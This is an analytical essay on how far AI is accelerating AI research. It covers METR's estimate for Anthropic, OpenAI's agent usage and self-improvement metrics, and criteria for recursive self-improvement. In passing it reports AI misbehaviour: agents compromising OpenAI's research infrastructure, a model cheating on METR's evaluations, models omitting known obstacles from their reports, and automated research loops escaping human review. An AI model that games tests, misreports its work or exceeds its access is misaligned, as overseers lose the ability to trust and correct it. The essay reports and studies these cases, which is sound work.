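| The same, with other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The same, with models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgment, including evidence that Anthropic redacted | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised METR |

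The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range comes mainly from different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed. These assumptions matter because the index has no natural unit, so one can't tell from a benchmark score whether going from 150 to 160 is as much progress as going from 140 to 150. Assumptions that stretch the upper part of the scale make recent progress look faster. Brinsa reports that METR found most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well, so there is no strong statistical reason to prefer 1.9 to many of the other values.

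Many of Anthropic's benchmarks are also close to saturated, which makes the newest models' capability hard to estimate. In the example above, going from 50% to 51% on a benchmark adds 0.4 points to a model's estimated capability, but going from 98% to 99% adds 7. A few mistakes in the answer key could therefore change the estimate a lot.

METR offers two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The figures for Anthropic's earlier progress may be too low, in which case 1.9 is an overestimate. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, which would be a reason to trust Anthropic's own trend more.

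A single large improvement can also look like a change of slope. If the index normally rises by 15 points a year and one unusually good model adds another 14, the index rises by 29 that year but by 15 again the next. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says the public models alone could fit a one-time jump at Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026. The unreleased models make this less plausible because they continued the faster rise. Including them raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9.

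A mixture of the two is still possible. dprkay found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits the data points quite well. A lasting acceleration therefore seems likely, but it could be a good deal smaller than the main estimate.

### Where the 80% comes from

METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration, a figure it did not calculate from a formula. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute. It judged that factors other than AI probably contributed a lot in late 2025 but much less by October 2026.

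AI could have this effect by making ideas quicker to implement. One researcher told METR in an interview that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more ideas. But another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much AI had contributed.

Most of METR's other reasons are secret. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and it removed more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the main categories removed were key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check.

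METR said that much of the unpublished evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, so publishing it would let outsiders test the 80% figure but might not settle whether it is right. For now, the figure is the opinion of a small team that saw far more than anyone else outside the company.

One rival explanation is that Anthropic's acceleration came from the same improvement in training that had sped up OpenAI a year earlier. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues for this in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of comments. OpenAI's progress on the public version of the index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Coding agents were too weak at the time to have caused this. Anthropic had no such acceleration in 2024 but had a similar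 one in late 2025.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives this some support. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models. The explanation would also fit METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers, because the earlier rate would already include much of OpenAI's acceleration.

METR's account is partly compatible with this, since it also gives other factors a large role in late 2025. The two accounts differ on what has kept progress fast since then. The public scores are not enough to settle this, because OpenAI's index also kept rising at the faster rate after 2024 without much help from agents. If AI became the main cause during 2026, the evidence for that is mostly in the material Anthropic redacted.

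Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, raises a different objection. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing used to train models, but researchers also need computing for experiments. If AI lets them test more ideas, the company has a strong incentive to buy more chips to run the tests. Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in which progress in methods is proportional to

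(labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

Suppose AI doubles the effective labour and the company also doubles its research compute. Progress is then twice as fast, but AI alone would have made it only 46% faster. Reasoning this way, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. The estimate is based on Anthropic's incentives rather than on a published record of its research compute. If the company bought the extra chips only because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI is still an indirect cause of all the progress made with those chips. But a company that couldn't get more chips would benefit much less from AI.

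### What Anthropic counts

People often quote figures from Anthropic's essay on AI building itself as signs of a speed-up. As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared production codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. That figure leaves out scripts and experimental code. Anthropic's leaders have estimated that the share is 90% or more with them included.

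The share of code that Claude writes doesn't determine how much faster the work goes. Suppose a team used to write 100 lines a day. If Claude now writes 80 of those lines and people write 20, Claude's share is 80% but the team produces no more than before. If people still write 100 lines and Claude adds 400, Claude's share is also 80%, but the team produces five times as much.

The same problem affects Anthropic's September estimates of how much of its research AI performs or leads. An agent could lead a project that takes as long as before, or one that nobody would otherwise have bothered to do. A rising share shows that people are delegating more, and Mowshowitz quotes a forecast, based on this trend, that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027. But Anthropic would need a separate measurement to find out whether the research then goes faster.

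Anthropic reports a measure of output too, the number of lines of code its engineers merge per day. In the second quarter of 2026, they merged eight times as many as in 2024. The multiple was 2.5 in the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 in the first quarter of 2026. (Anthropic also gives the baseline as 2021 to 2025, but output had already begun to rise in 2025.) Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity, because it counts lines and not their value.

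Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to estimate how much eight times the code would increase research output (Kwa, 2026). If researchers used to spend half their time on code and AI doesn't help with anything else, their total output in a standard economic model rises to about 2.8 times what it was (the square root of 8). Output grows less than code because extra code is worth less and less when thinking, reading and discussing results go no faster. Kwa found that the answer changes surprisingly little if code is a better or worse substitute for the other work, as long as researchers divide their time sensibly.

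The estimate depends more on what the new code is like. In an earlier METR trial, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. If the same is true at Anthropic, the real increase in code is by a factor of about 4.4, and in a more detailed version of Kwa's model, a researcher's output rises by a factor of 1.8 to 2.1. Some of the code may also be barely useful. Kwa's colleagues use AI to build things they would never have written by hand, such as a diagram of how all the tasks in a project depend on each other. Kwa still thinks the output of Anthropic's researchers has probably more than doubled, though others at METR disagree.

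Even if researchers get 2.8 times as much done with the same computing power, research would not be twice as fast, because experiments need computing power as well as people. Greenblatt's formula gives a speed-up of about 1.8 times. With the allowance for longer code, it is about 1.4 or 1.5 times. An eightfold increase in code is therefore consistent with both METR's estimate and a much smaller speed-up.

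### What employees report

Anthropic also polled 130 people from its research teams in March 2026. The median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. The question was about projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude some barely useful work. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because many people may not have considered the question carefully.

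Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls a literal fourfold productivity gain very unlikely. AI would have to be as useful as giving every technical employee four hours for each hour they work now, for meetings and thinking as well as coding.

By October the estimates were higher. Staff voted with emoji reactions in informal Slack polls, and on average they said the best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence.

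METR has good reason to be cautious. In a 2025 trial, it randomly chose which tasks experienced open-source developers could use AI for. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. Some of the slowdown came from inexperience with the tools, which is unlikely to be a problem at Anthropic, and models have improved a lot since then. The trial still shows that people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up.

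Staff surveys may exaggerate AI's benefits, but trials, the obvious alternative, have become harder to run and now tend to understate them. METR (2026) found in February that its newer study was missing tasks on which developers expected AI to help a lot, as well as the developers who rely on AI most, and concluded that its estimate was probably a lower bound. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, may also have affected who took part.

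METR had already objected to Anthropic's use of a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report, which cited the answers as evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research. METR criticised the small sample, the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed, based on other evidence, that the risk was very low, but thought the report did not adequately support that conclusion. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including this survey.

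These problems also affect surveys that suggest a large speed-up. However, Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the figure of twelve may be less absurd than it looks. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

The reasoning starts from METR's factor of two. Models improve through more training compute and better methods. Suppose each normally supplies half of the progress. If training compute keeps growing at the old rate, methods must improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If these matter equally and only labour speeds up, researchers would have to work nine times as fast, because methods would improve only by the square root of the speedup in labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra gets a range of about four to nine, then raises the estimate to around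 ten because faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner.

This is close to what the staff reported, but the agreement is weaker than it seems. If AI is responsible for only part of the acceleration, or if Anthropic also bought more research compute, a much smaller increase in labour would be enough. The calculation explains why researchers could feel several times faster while the company's models improve only twice as fast. An experiment that used to take two days to set up may now take an afternoon, but researchers still have to wait for chips to run it.

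### The August risk report

The size of the speed-up matters for Anthropic's own rules. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities, includes an early-warning threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates progress. As Cotra describes the July 2026 version, Anthropic reaches the threshold if two things are true:

1. Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
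2. The cause is plausibly AI automating the research, and not faster growth in computing or other inputs.

Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI had greatly sped up its research, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reported that the company was less confident of this than before, because its most concrete tests were becoming too easy for further improvement to show.

METR also read a private version of the report, which was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true factor could plausibly exceed two. Using figures from the private report, METR calculated that one of the leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

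That seems right, because a difference of 0.03 is tiny compared with an uncertainty range of just over one to nearly three. Someone who read only the public version would not have known how close the company's estimate was to its threshold.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models it had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thinks it's plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic later said in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra believes it already has.

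Part of the disagreement may come from measuring different things. Anthropic's public statement compares the pace of its research with what it would be without AI, while the first condition of the threshold compares total progress with an earlier rate. Suppose progress is twice as fast as before and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase. Without AI, progress would still be 1.2 times as fast as before, so AI has multiplied the pace by about 1.7, and Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" is true. The first condition is also met, and the second may be met, since it requires only that AI is a plausible cause.

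The choice of baseline could favour Anthropic's position. METR compares recent progress with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's progress may have been unusually slow in its comparison period. If Anthropic progressed faster before then, doubling the average would not be enough to reach the threshold. It is reasonable to think Anthropic has crossed the threshold, but METR's published figures don't prove that it has.

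### Work that is hard to specify

According to AP's (2026) summary of METR's finding, Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's own conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, where someone can state clearly what to do and grade the result. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it is unclear how well findings from such tasks apply to more complex work.

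Even a programming task can be less well specified than it looks. METR's *Notes* report that software project maintainers would reject about half of recent agents' code changes that passed the tests in a version of SWE-bench. A change can fix the bug and still be too clumsy to keep. A model could therefore gain many points on an index of this kind without becoming equally more useful to the people who review its work.

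Anthropic's models have improved quickly at some well-specified research tasks. Anthropic gives each new model the code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. By April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns against reading these results as a speed-up in real training, because they depend heavily on how inefficient the original code was.

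Anthropic has also tried to measure its models' judgment. It found 129 moments in real research sessions where a person had taken an unhelpful detour. It showed models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, compared each model's suggestion with the person's choice. It rated the model's suggestion better 51% of the time for the best model in November 2025 and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

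But these were cases where the person had chosen badly. In another 127 cases, where the person's next step was already good, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The models are getting better at avoiding other people's mistakes, which is useful, but a researcher who took their advice at every step would often give up a better idea. These short decisions also don't test whether a model can choose a question worth months of work.

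Similarly, METR's interviews suggest that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, although researchers described "signs of life". Most of the acceleration METR describes therefore comes from AI helping people with their research, even though Claude writes most of Anthropic's code.

People also have to keep up with the additional work. Anthropic has found that human code review has become a bottleneck and that its staff have far more ideas and prototypes than they can pursue. If AI doesn't speed up half of the work in a project, the project can go at most twice as fast, however quickly AI does the rest. Companies can raise that limit by automating more of the reviewing, which Anthropic has started to do. It estimates that an automatic review by Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures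 of its website.

METR's estimate also doesn't show whether safety research has sped up as much as work to make models more capable. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between the two, but Anthropic stopped the check before METR had reached a conclusion.

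## How much of OpenAI's research its agents do

OpenAI has published its own measurements of how its researchers use agents, whereas METR's estimate for Anthropic came from outsiders who examined the company's records. On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern". Its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

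OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced both deadlines in October 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. The company was then aiming for a fully automated researcher, according to *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a ‘legitimate AI researcher’ by 2028*. The September post describes one that works under human supervision on deep learning and alignment. A system that does whole projects while people oversee it could fit both descriptions, but neither includes a test for whether OpenAI has succeeded.

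The intern goal has a similar problem. OpenAI bases its claim on its own measurements, but the main text of the post doesn't give a success rate an intern must reach. Readers have to judge the claim from the data, which Fortune (2026) called unusually granular.

### What the usage figures count

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so this is about 25 hours of agent time per person per day. One person could reach that by running four agents at once for a little over six hours. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than people's total working time, so the ratio more than tripled over the summer.

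Spending on agents rose quickly too. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) reads the company's chart as showing about $50 in April and $150 in June. His best guess is that the jump in late July came when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, some of the increase may reflect a higher price per token rather than more work.

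The heaviest tenth of users each spent more than $7,000 a day, so few people are probably close to the average of 3.1. OpenAI also counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

eWeek points out that the 3.1 figure shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. It isn't a very good measure of work either. An agent that spends six hours on a hopeless approach adds six hours to the total, while one that does a day's work in twenty minutes adds only twenty minutes.

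The number of experiments per active experimenter is closer to a measure of research output, and in August it was the highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. But the company's computing power had grown a lot, so people would probably have run more experiments anyway. Changes in how researchers get technical help are more convincing evidence. Researchers now post less often in one of the main internal channels for such help, and one team stopped holding its troubleshooting sessions after attendance fell. OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that has taken over the questions. Agents therefore seem to have taken over much of the everyday debugging, which is one of the quickest jobs to check.

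OpenAI also sorted the agents' output into six phases of AI research defined by Epoch AI: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. In January, most of the output was code for research and infrastructure. By August, every category had grown, and technical help and the monitoring of training runs had grown notably. High-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the output.

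However, these shares are based on tokens, which are a poor guide to who makes the decisions. An agent might need thousands of tokens to write a data filter and only a dozen to recommend stopping a month-long training run. According to OpenAI, people still choose what to work on and which findings to follow up, and make the final decisions about scaling up, pausing or releasing a system.

### How often agents finish without help

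To find out whether agents succeed, OpenAI used another AI system to classify the tasks researchers had given them. It grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably have needed, and counted only those whose outcome it could determine. Between January and July, success rates generally rose at several task lengths.

But over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group involved at least one human intervention, so agents succeeded without help in fewer than half of all attempts. OpenAI's text doesn't give the exact rates, but if agents succeeded at 70% of these tasks and needed help in 55% of the successes, they would have finished about 32% of the tasks without help.

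An intervention doesn't prove that the agent would otherwise have failed, because the researcher may only have added a detail missing from the original request. The figure also covers six months, so it includes older models. On the other hand, leaving out tasks with uncertain outcomes may make the agents look better than they are. It is easy to check that a bug is fixed, but often harder to check that an analysis supports its conclusion, and in the shadow evaluations agents were much weaker at analysis than at fixing bugs.

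The definition of an intern includes tasks that take a few days, whereas four to eight hours is a day's work at most. METR's horizons of up to 27 hours make it plausible that agents sometimes complete the longer tasks, at least when these are self-contained. OpenAI's claim is probably true, mainly because the definition requires only that a system can do such tasks, even if people direct it throughout.

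People also showed over the summer that they could interrupt the research. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In August, it placed further restrictions on Astra after early evidence that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. In the workloads OpenAI analysed, the number of chips used for Astra-class models fell by 59.2% over the next week, but the number used for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. Because OpenAI could restrict one model while continuing its other research, a limit of this kind may slow overall progress less than it seems to.

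### The self-improvement index

How much researchers use agents depends on which tasks they choose to hand over. OpenAI also tests its new models on research tasks that it chooses. GPT-5.5 scored 41.7% on OpenAI's self-improvement index, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9%. The index presumably combines the five tests that OpenAI describes in its safety report on GPT-5.6.

| Test | What the model has to do | How OpenAI scores it |
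|---|---|---|
| Research debugging | Find and fix real bugs from OpenAI's experiments that took its researchers hours or days | Share of problems solved |
| KernelGen 1P | Write fast low-level code for OpenAI's own hardware | Correctness, and speed compared with a baseline |
| NanoGPT | Make a small language model reach a set quality with less training time | Share of the baseline time saved |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Improve a small open model in five hours on one chip | Share of the gap closed to a fully trained version |
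| MLE-Bench Revised | Solve 72 problems like those in data science competitions | Rank among a set of strong solutions |

The debugging test also includes six tasks in which the model has to detect misbehaviour or a faulty training environment without a hint about what to look for.

OpenAI's written account of the tests doesn't explain how to weight them when combining them into one number. The weights matter because the percentages measure different things. On NanoGPT, 50% means training twice as fast as the baseline, and the best human solution, at 72.38%, is about 3.6 times as fast. On the debugging test, 50% means half the bugs remain. Outsiders also can't repeat the debugging test or KernelGen, because these use the company's internal experiments and hardware.

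OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol improved on GPT-5.5 in debugging, NanoGPT and PostTrainBench Lite, so the index's rise of 16.2 points did not come from just one of its five tests. But OpenAI also found that its GPT-5.6 models often relied on a narrow set of strategies in PostTrainBench Lite. Lim and colleagues had found much the same with other agents.

The 57.9% score doesn't measure how much of a self-improving loop OpenAI has completed, because none of the five tests requires a model to choose a research question or decide what goes into the next large model. OpenAI also warns that NanoGPT doesn't demonstrate the ability to design and operate a training run at the largest scale. Even a perfect score would leave those jobs untested, and a perfect score is impossible on NanoGPT because it would require training a model in zero time.

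An ordinary average can also hide a complete failure, unlike the geometric mean in Anthropic's study of ten faults. With five tests, a model could fail one entirely and still score up to 80%. In a real loop, people would have to do the work the model couldn't, which would delay the research. The tests also don't measure whether a model that an agent has improved is better at improving the next model, which self-improvement would require.

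METR also tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon on software tasks, but the model cheated so often that METR didn't consider the result reliable. METR judged from other evaluations and from incident reports that OpenAI shared that the model would not enable fully automated AI research.

The scores are hard to compare over a longer period because OpenAI keeps having to replace its tests. OpenAI tested GPT-5.2 on four, including PaperBench and a set of real code changes. By the time of GPT-5.6, one of the later tests had become too easy, and another turned out to contain problems that no model could solve under the test conditions.

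For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI gives a written score only for debugging, 78.05%, which matches 32 of the 41 bugs. This score isn't directly comparable with the 57.9%, which is for the whole index rather than a single test. OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol on NanoGPT. The smaller GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna did slightly worse at debugging than the models they replaced.

### What a High rating means

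OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out when a model's capabilities call for stronger safeguards. In the April 2025 version, which OpenAI still cited for GPT-5.6, a model rates High for AI self-improvement if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. The baseline is how those researchers worked in 2024.

The framework equates the next level, Critical, with recursive self-improvement. A model reaches it by being a superhuman research scientist, or by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeping up that pace for several months. High therefore describes research in which people still do the researcher's job, with very effective assistance.

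On November 17, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol below High. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as calling Astra the first High model it is "deploying externally", so an internal model may have reached High earlier.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the evaluations behind this rating from those it includes only for information. The earlier GPT-6 Astra fell short of OpenAI's "indicative threshold" for High on the debugging test. GPT-6.2 Astra probably got its rating largely by passing such thresholds.

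Such tests are only indirect evidence that a model meets the definition. A model that fixes most of 41 difficult bugs would be useful, but the definition is about how much more OpenAI's researchers get done. To measure that, the company would have to compare their work with what they did in 2024, but its data on experiments starts in January 2025. It could also let researchers use the new model for some projects and an older one for others, though METR's trials have shown how hard such comparisons have become.

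A researcher can also rely on a mid-career engineer's reports. According to the OpenAI summary that Mowshowitz quotes, both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. If a researcher has to check for these omissions, some of the time saved is lost. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI for admitting that the model had reached High, but doubts that OpenAI's additional monitoring would be enough in the cases that matter most.

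OpenAI announced its intern ten weeks before it gave a model the rating that stands for a mid-career engineer. The company supported the announcement mainly with data on how its staff use agents, and seems to have based the rating mainly on tests, so the timing doesn't mean that its agents advanced by several years of a human career in ten weeks.

### The British government's warning

On November 30, the British government published a letter, dated the day before, from the directors of AISI, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK PM Andy Burnham warns AI could advance faster than humans can* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report, Burnham said on November 30 that AI could improve faster than people can keep it under control. He cited an AISI finding that recursive self-improvement had sped up sharply in recent months.

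AISI's primer, published on the same day, uses "recursive self-improvement" to mean the full automation of AI research, with no need for human intervention. It calls the growing use of agents "AI R&D automation". This growing use is most likely what has sped up, rather than AI systems improving themselves without people. OpenAI's figures for the summer show the same trend.

OpenAI also blurs the distinction by presenting its usage data as a snapshot of progress toward recursive self-improvement. It wants the law to require AI companies to track this progress publicly. Such a law would need to define a task, a success and an intervention, or companies could report very different numbers for the same amount of automation.

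## What would count as recursive self-improvement

A law that made companies track recursive self-improvement would have to define the term. Writers have used it for several processes, and how fast they expect AI to improve depends partly on which one they mean.

### From Good's machine to automated research

Good (1962) described recursive self-improvement before it had that name. He imagined building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a baby, and then, for a little more money, a baby Newton. People would educate this last machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one.

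*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines. This definition implies that an ultraintelligent machine would outperform human designers, but it doesn't determine how much better each new machine would be or how long it would take to build.

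*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that rewrites its own code only after proving that making the change now will bring more expected reward than leaving the code alone. One part of the program does its ordinary work, and another searches for a rewrite and a proof that it meets this condition. The proofs start from axioms that describe the hardware, the program's own code, its surroundings and the reward it should maximise. When the search succeeds, the program makes the change, which may replace any part of the code, including the proof searcher.

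The value of leaving the code alone includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later. Suppose the machine has 100 hours to run and earns 1 point an hour. It finds a rewrite that would earn 2 points an hour, or 200 in total, but would delete the proof searcher. If it can expect to find a rewrite that earns 3 points an hour after 10 more hours of searching, leaving the code alone is worth 10 + 3 × 90 = 280 points. The machine therefore can't prove that the first rewrite is better, and it keeps searching.

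The machine may even replace its goal, but only if it can prove that the new goal is better by the standard of the old one. It has to ignore any improvement it can't prove. This would rule out nearly every change to a language model, because nobody has axioms from which to prove that changing billions of weights will lead to better research. Developers instead make the change and measure what happens. One of Schmidhuber's earlier methods was closer to this. A learner kept a change to itself if it had earned rewards faster since making it, and otherwise undid the change.

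In *Hard Takeoff*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) used "recursive self-improvement" for an AI that rewrites its own cognitive algorithms. People add to their knowledge, but their brains stay much the same. Yudkowsky compared this difference to the difference between spending a bond's interest and reinvesting it. Over 20 years, a $100 bond that pays 10% a year earns $200 if the owner spends the interest and about $573 if the owner buys more bonds with it. He thought a mind that improved itself would either run out of improvements quickly or improve explosively, because anything in between would need exactly the right rate of diminishing returns. A commenter objected that the growth rate in an equation for this process can take any value, so there is no sharp line between slow and fast.

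AI companies now mostly use "recursive self-improvement" differently. Anthropic uses it for an AI system that can design and develop its successor with full autonomy, which is close to AISI's definition. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord uses the term much more broadly, including research in which people still do almost all the work and cases where the gains soon fizzle out.

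### Whether automated research deserves the name

Lermen, in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, argues that Yudkowsky's process and automated research differ in important ways. In Lermen's example, a model realises that its working memory is too small for good research. A mind that understood its own workings could enlarge the memory directly, but a language model might have no idea how, because it understands its weights no better than people do. It would have to collect better data, adjust settings, improve the training environments and see whether the scores go up, as human researchers do.

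Lermen thinks this makes a sudden takeoff less certain and makes it harder for an AI to pass on its goals. An AI that understood how its preferences were stored might preserve them. Automated researchers, however, would face the same alignment problem as people, and each generation could drift further from the original goals. Lermen adds that the new models might learn to cheat in training environments designed by their less capable predecessors.

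The main reply appeared under Yudkowsky's post in 2008. A reader wrote that there is nothing magic about "self", because if an AI can write a better AI, it makes no difference whether it calls the new code itself. The same reader granted that keeping the goals the same may be harder when the code is new. Another reader made a guess that describes today's language models well: an AI's mind would consist mostly of learned connections, not code, so the AI might be unable to reorganise its own mind but still able to build a better one.

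The reply seems right about the term "recursive self-improvement". Lermen treats Yudkowsky's meaning as the original one, but Good had already described machines that design other machines, and automated research fits that description. An agent that can read and edit its own harness but can't read its weights is an intermediate case.

But Lermen is right that forecasts for one process don't automatically apply to the other. A mind editing its running code might finish a round of improvement in minutes, while a company that has to train a new model may need months. If each round makes AI 10% better, four rounds in a year make it 46% better, while weekly rounds make it about 142 times as good. Ord shows that growth can't head to infinity by a fixed date unless the length of a round, which he calls the generation time, shrinks toward zero. So Yudkowsky's argument alone isn't enough reason to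 expect a takeoff within days from a process that includes long training runs.

The difference may not last, because Lermen expects automated researchers to eventually find more interpretable designs, which would let an AI edit itself directly. In the meantime, Lermen expects automated research to speed up AI development substantially. Lermen also expects people to lose control in the end, whichever process comes first.

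### Five conditions and how to test them

The Institute for Security and Technology, a policy organisation starting a project on the subject, says there are no agreed signals for when self-improvement should lead to closer monitoring. Chen and colleagues' survey of 1,250 papers offers a starting point, sorting the field by what a system improves and who checks the improvement.

A system can improve its behaviour in use, its weights through training, the evaluator that scores it, or the research process itself. People may review every change, or they may audit the outcomes and decide what to release while an automatic signal provides the scores. In a closed loop, the system makes, checks and applies its own changes without human review. Nearly all of the papers describe the second arrangement, where people audit. Chen and colleagues reserve the term "open-ended" self-improvement for systems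 that also change the standard by which they judge improvements.

They point out that this classification takes the goal as given and doesn't show whether one improvement helps to produce the next. The second omission is serious here because a system could be in the most autonomous category and still not get any better at improving itself. Five conditions cover both omissions.

1. The system changes something that makes it capable, such as its weights, its harness or the method that trains it. To test this, undo the change and see whether the system does worse on a held-out test. Correcting a single answer doesn't count, because the system is no better at the next question.
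2. Later versions inherit the change. To test this, build the next version in the usual way and see whether it still has the improvement. A better training recipe passes, but notes that disappear at the end of a session do not.
3. The new version is better at making improvements. To test this, give the old and new versions the same system to work on, with the same time and computing power, and compare how much each improves it. This is the ignition test.
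4. No step waits for a person, including choosing the goals and accepting the results. To test this, take people out for several rounds and see whether the work continues. People may still watch and may be able to stop it.
5. The standard of judgment stays sound when people can no longer check it. To test this, hide some expensive but reliable checks from the system, and see whether its judgments still agree with them after many rounds.

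The ignition test checks whether a new version of a system is better than the old one at improving models, which is easy to confuse with whether it is a better model overall. Suppose the old version can raise a small model's score from 50 to 55 in a week. If the new version can repeatedly raise the same model's score from 50 to 58 in the same time, it is a better improver. If it only reaches 55, it does not pass the test, though it may still be a much better product. Researchers have run a measured version of this test on AIDE², an agent that rewrites its own code.

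Many systems that improve round after round would not qualify as recursively self-improving. An agent could tune the same model a hundred times and greatly improve it while the agent itself stayed the same. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) therefore write in a second survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, that repeated optimisation alone isn't recursive improvement. They found that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing further ones, but they found no proof yet of self-improvement that reliably accelerates.

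A useful change can make further improvement impossible. Schmidhuber notes that if the best way to earn reward is to repeat one simple action forever, a Gödel machine may delete its own proof searcher.

The test of judgment is the weakest of the five. It can show that a system's judgment has gone wrong, but agreement with the hidden checks is only indirect evidence of how well the system judges questions that have no reliable check.

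### When people stop checking

AI can get better at improving AI while people check every step. Suppose a model proposes a new training method, and researchers test it, approve it, and use it to train the next model. If that model proposes better methods than its predecessor did, the improvements are building on one another.

But human review limits the speed and is already a bottleneck at Anthropic, so a company in this position has a strong reason to stop waiting for reviewers.

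Anthropic expects that once no step waits for a person, the pace will depend on computing power and on how quickly AI systems find more efficient methods. People would move to overseeing and verifying the work. They could still read the results afterwards and shut the process down, but the next round would begin whether or not they had finished reading.

Parts of this already exist. Chen and colleagues describe A-Evolve-Training, a system that ran the post-training of a model with 30 billion weights for several weeks with no human in the loop. It proposed changes to the data and the recipe, launched the runs and decided what to keep. Its model scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard and came eighth of roughly 4,000, while the top human entry scored 0.87. People set the goal and limited what the system could change, so it doesn't fully meet the condition, which includes choosing goals.

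An AI can work without people and still do work that people can judge. A-Evolve-Training did work that any specialist could have reviewed. Training on human-supervisable tasks may stop being enough when an AI has to choose between, say, two research programmes that nobody understands. A model trained on such tasks has practised on choices that people, or tests they wrote, could score. What it learned may carry over to the harder choice, but no score has ever shown whether it does.

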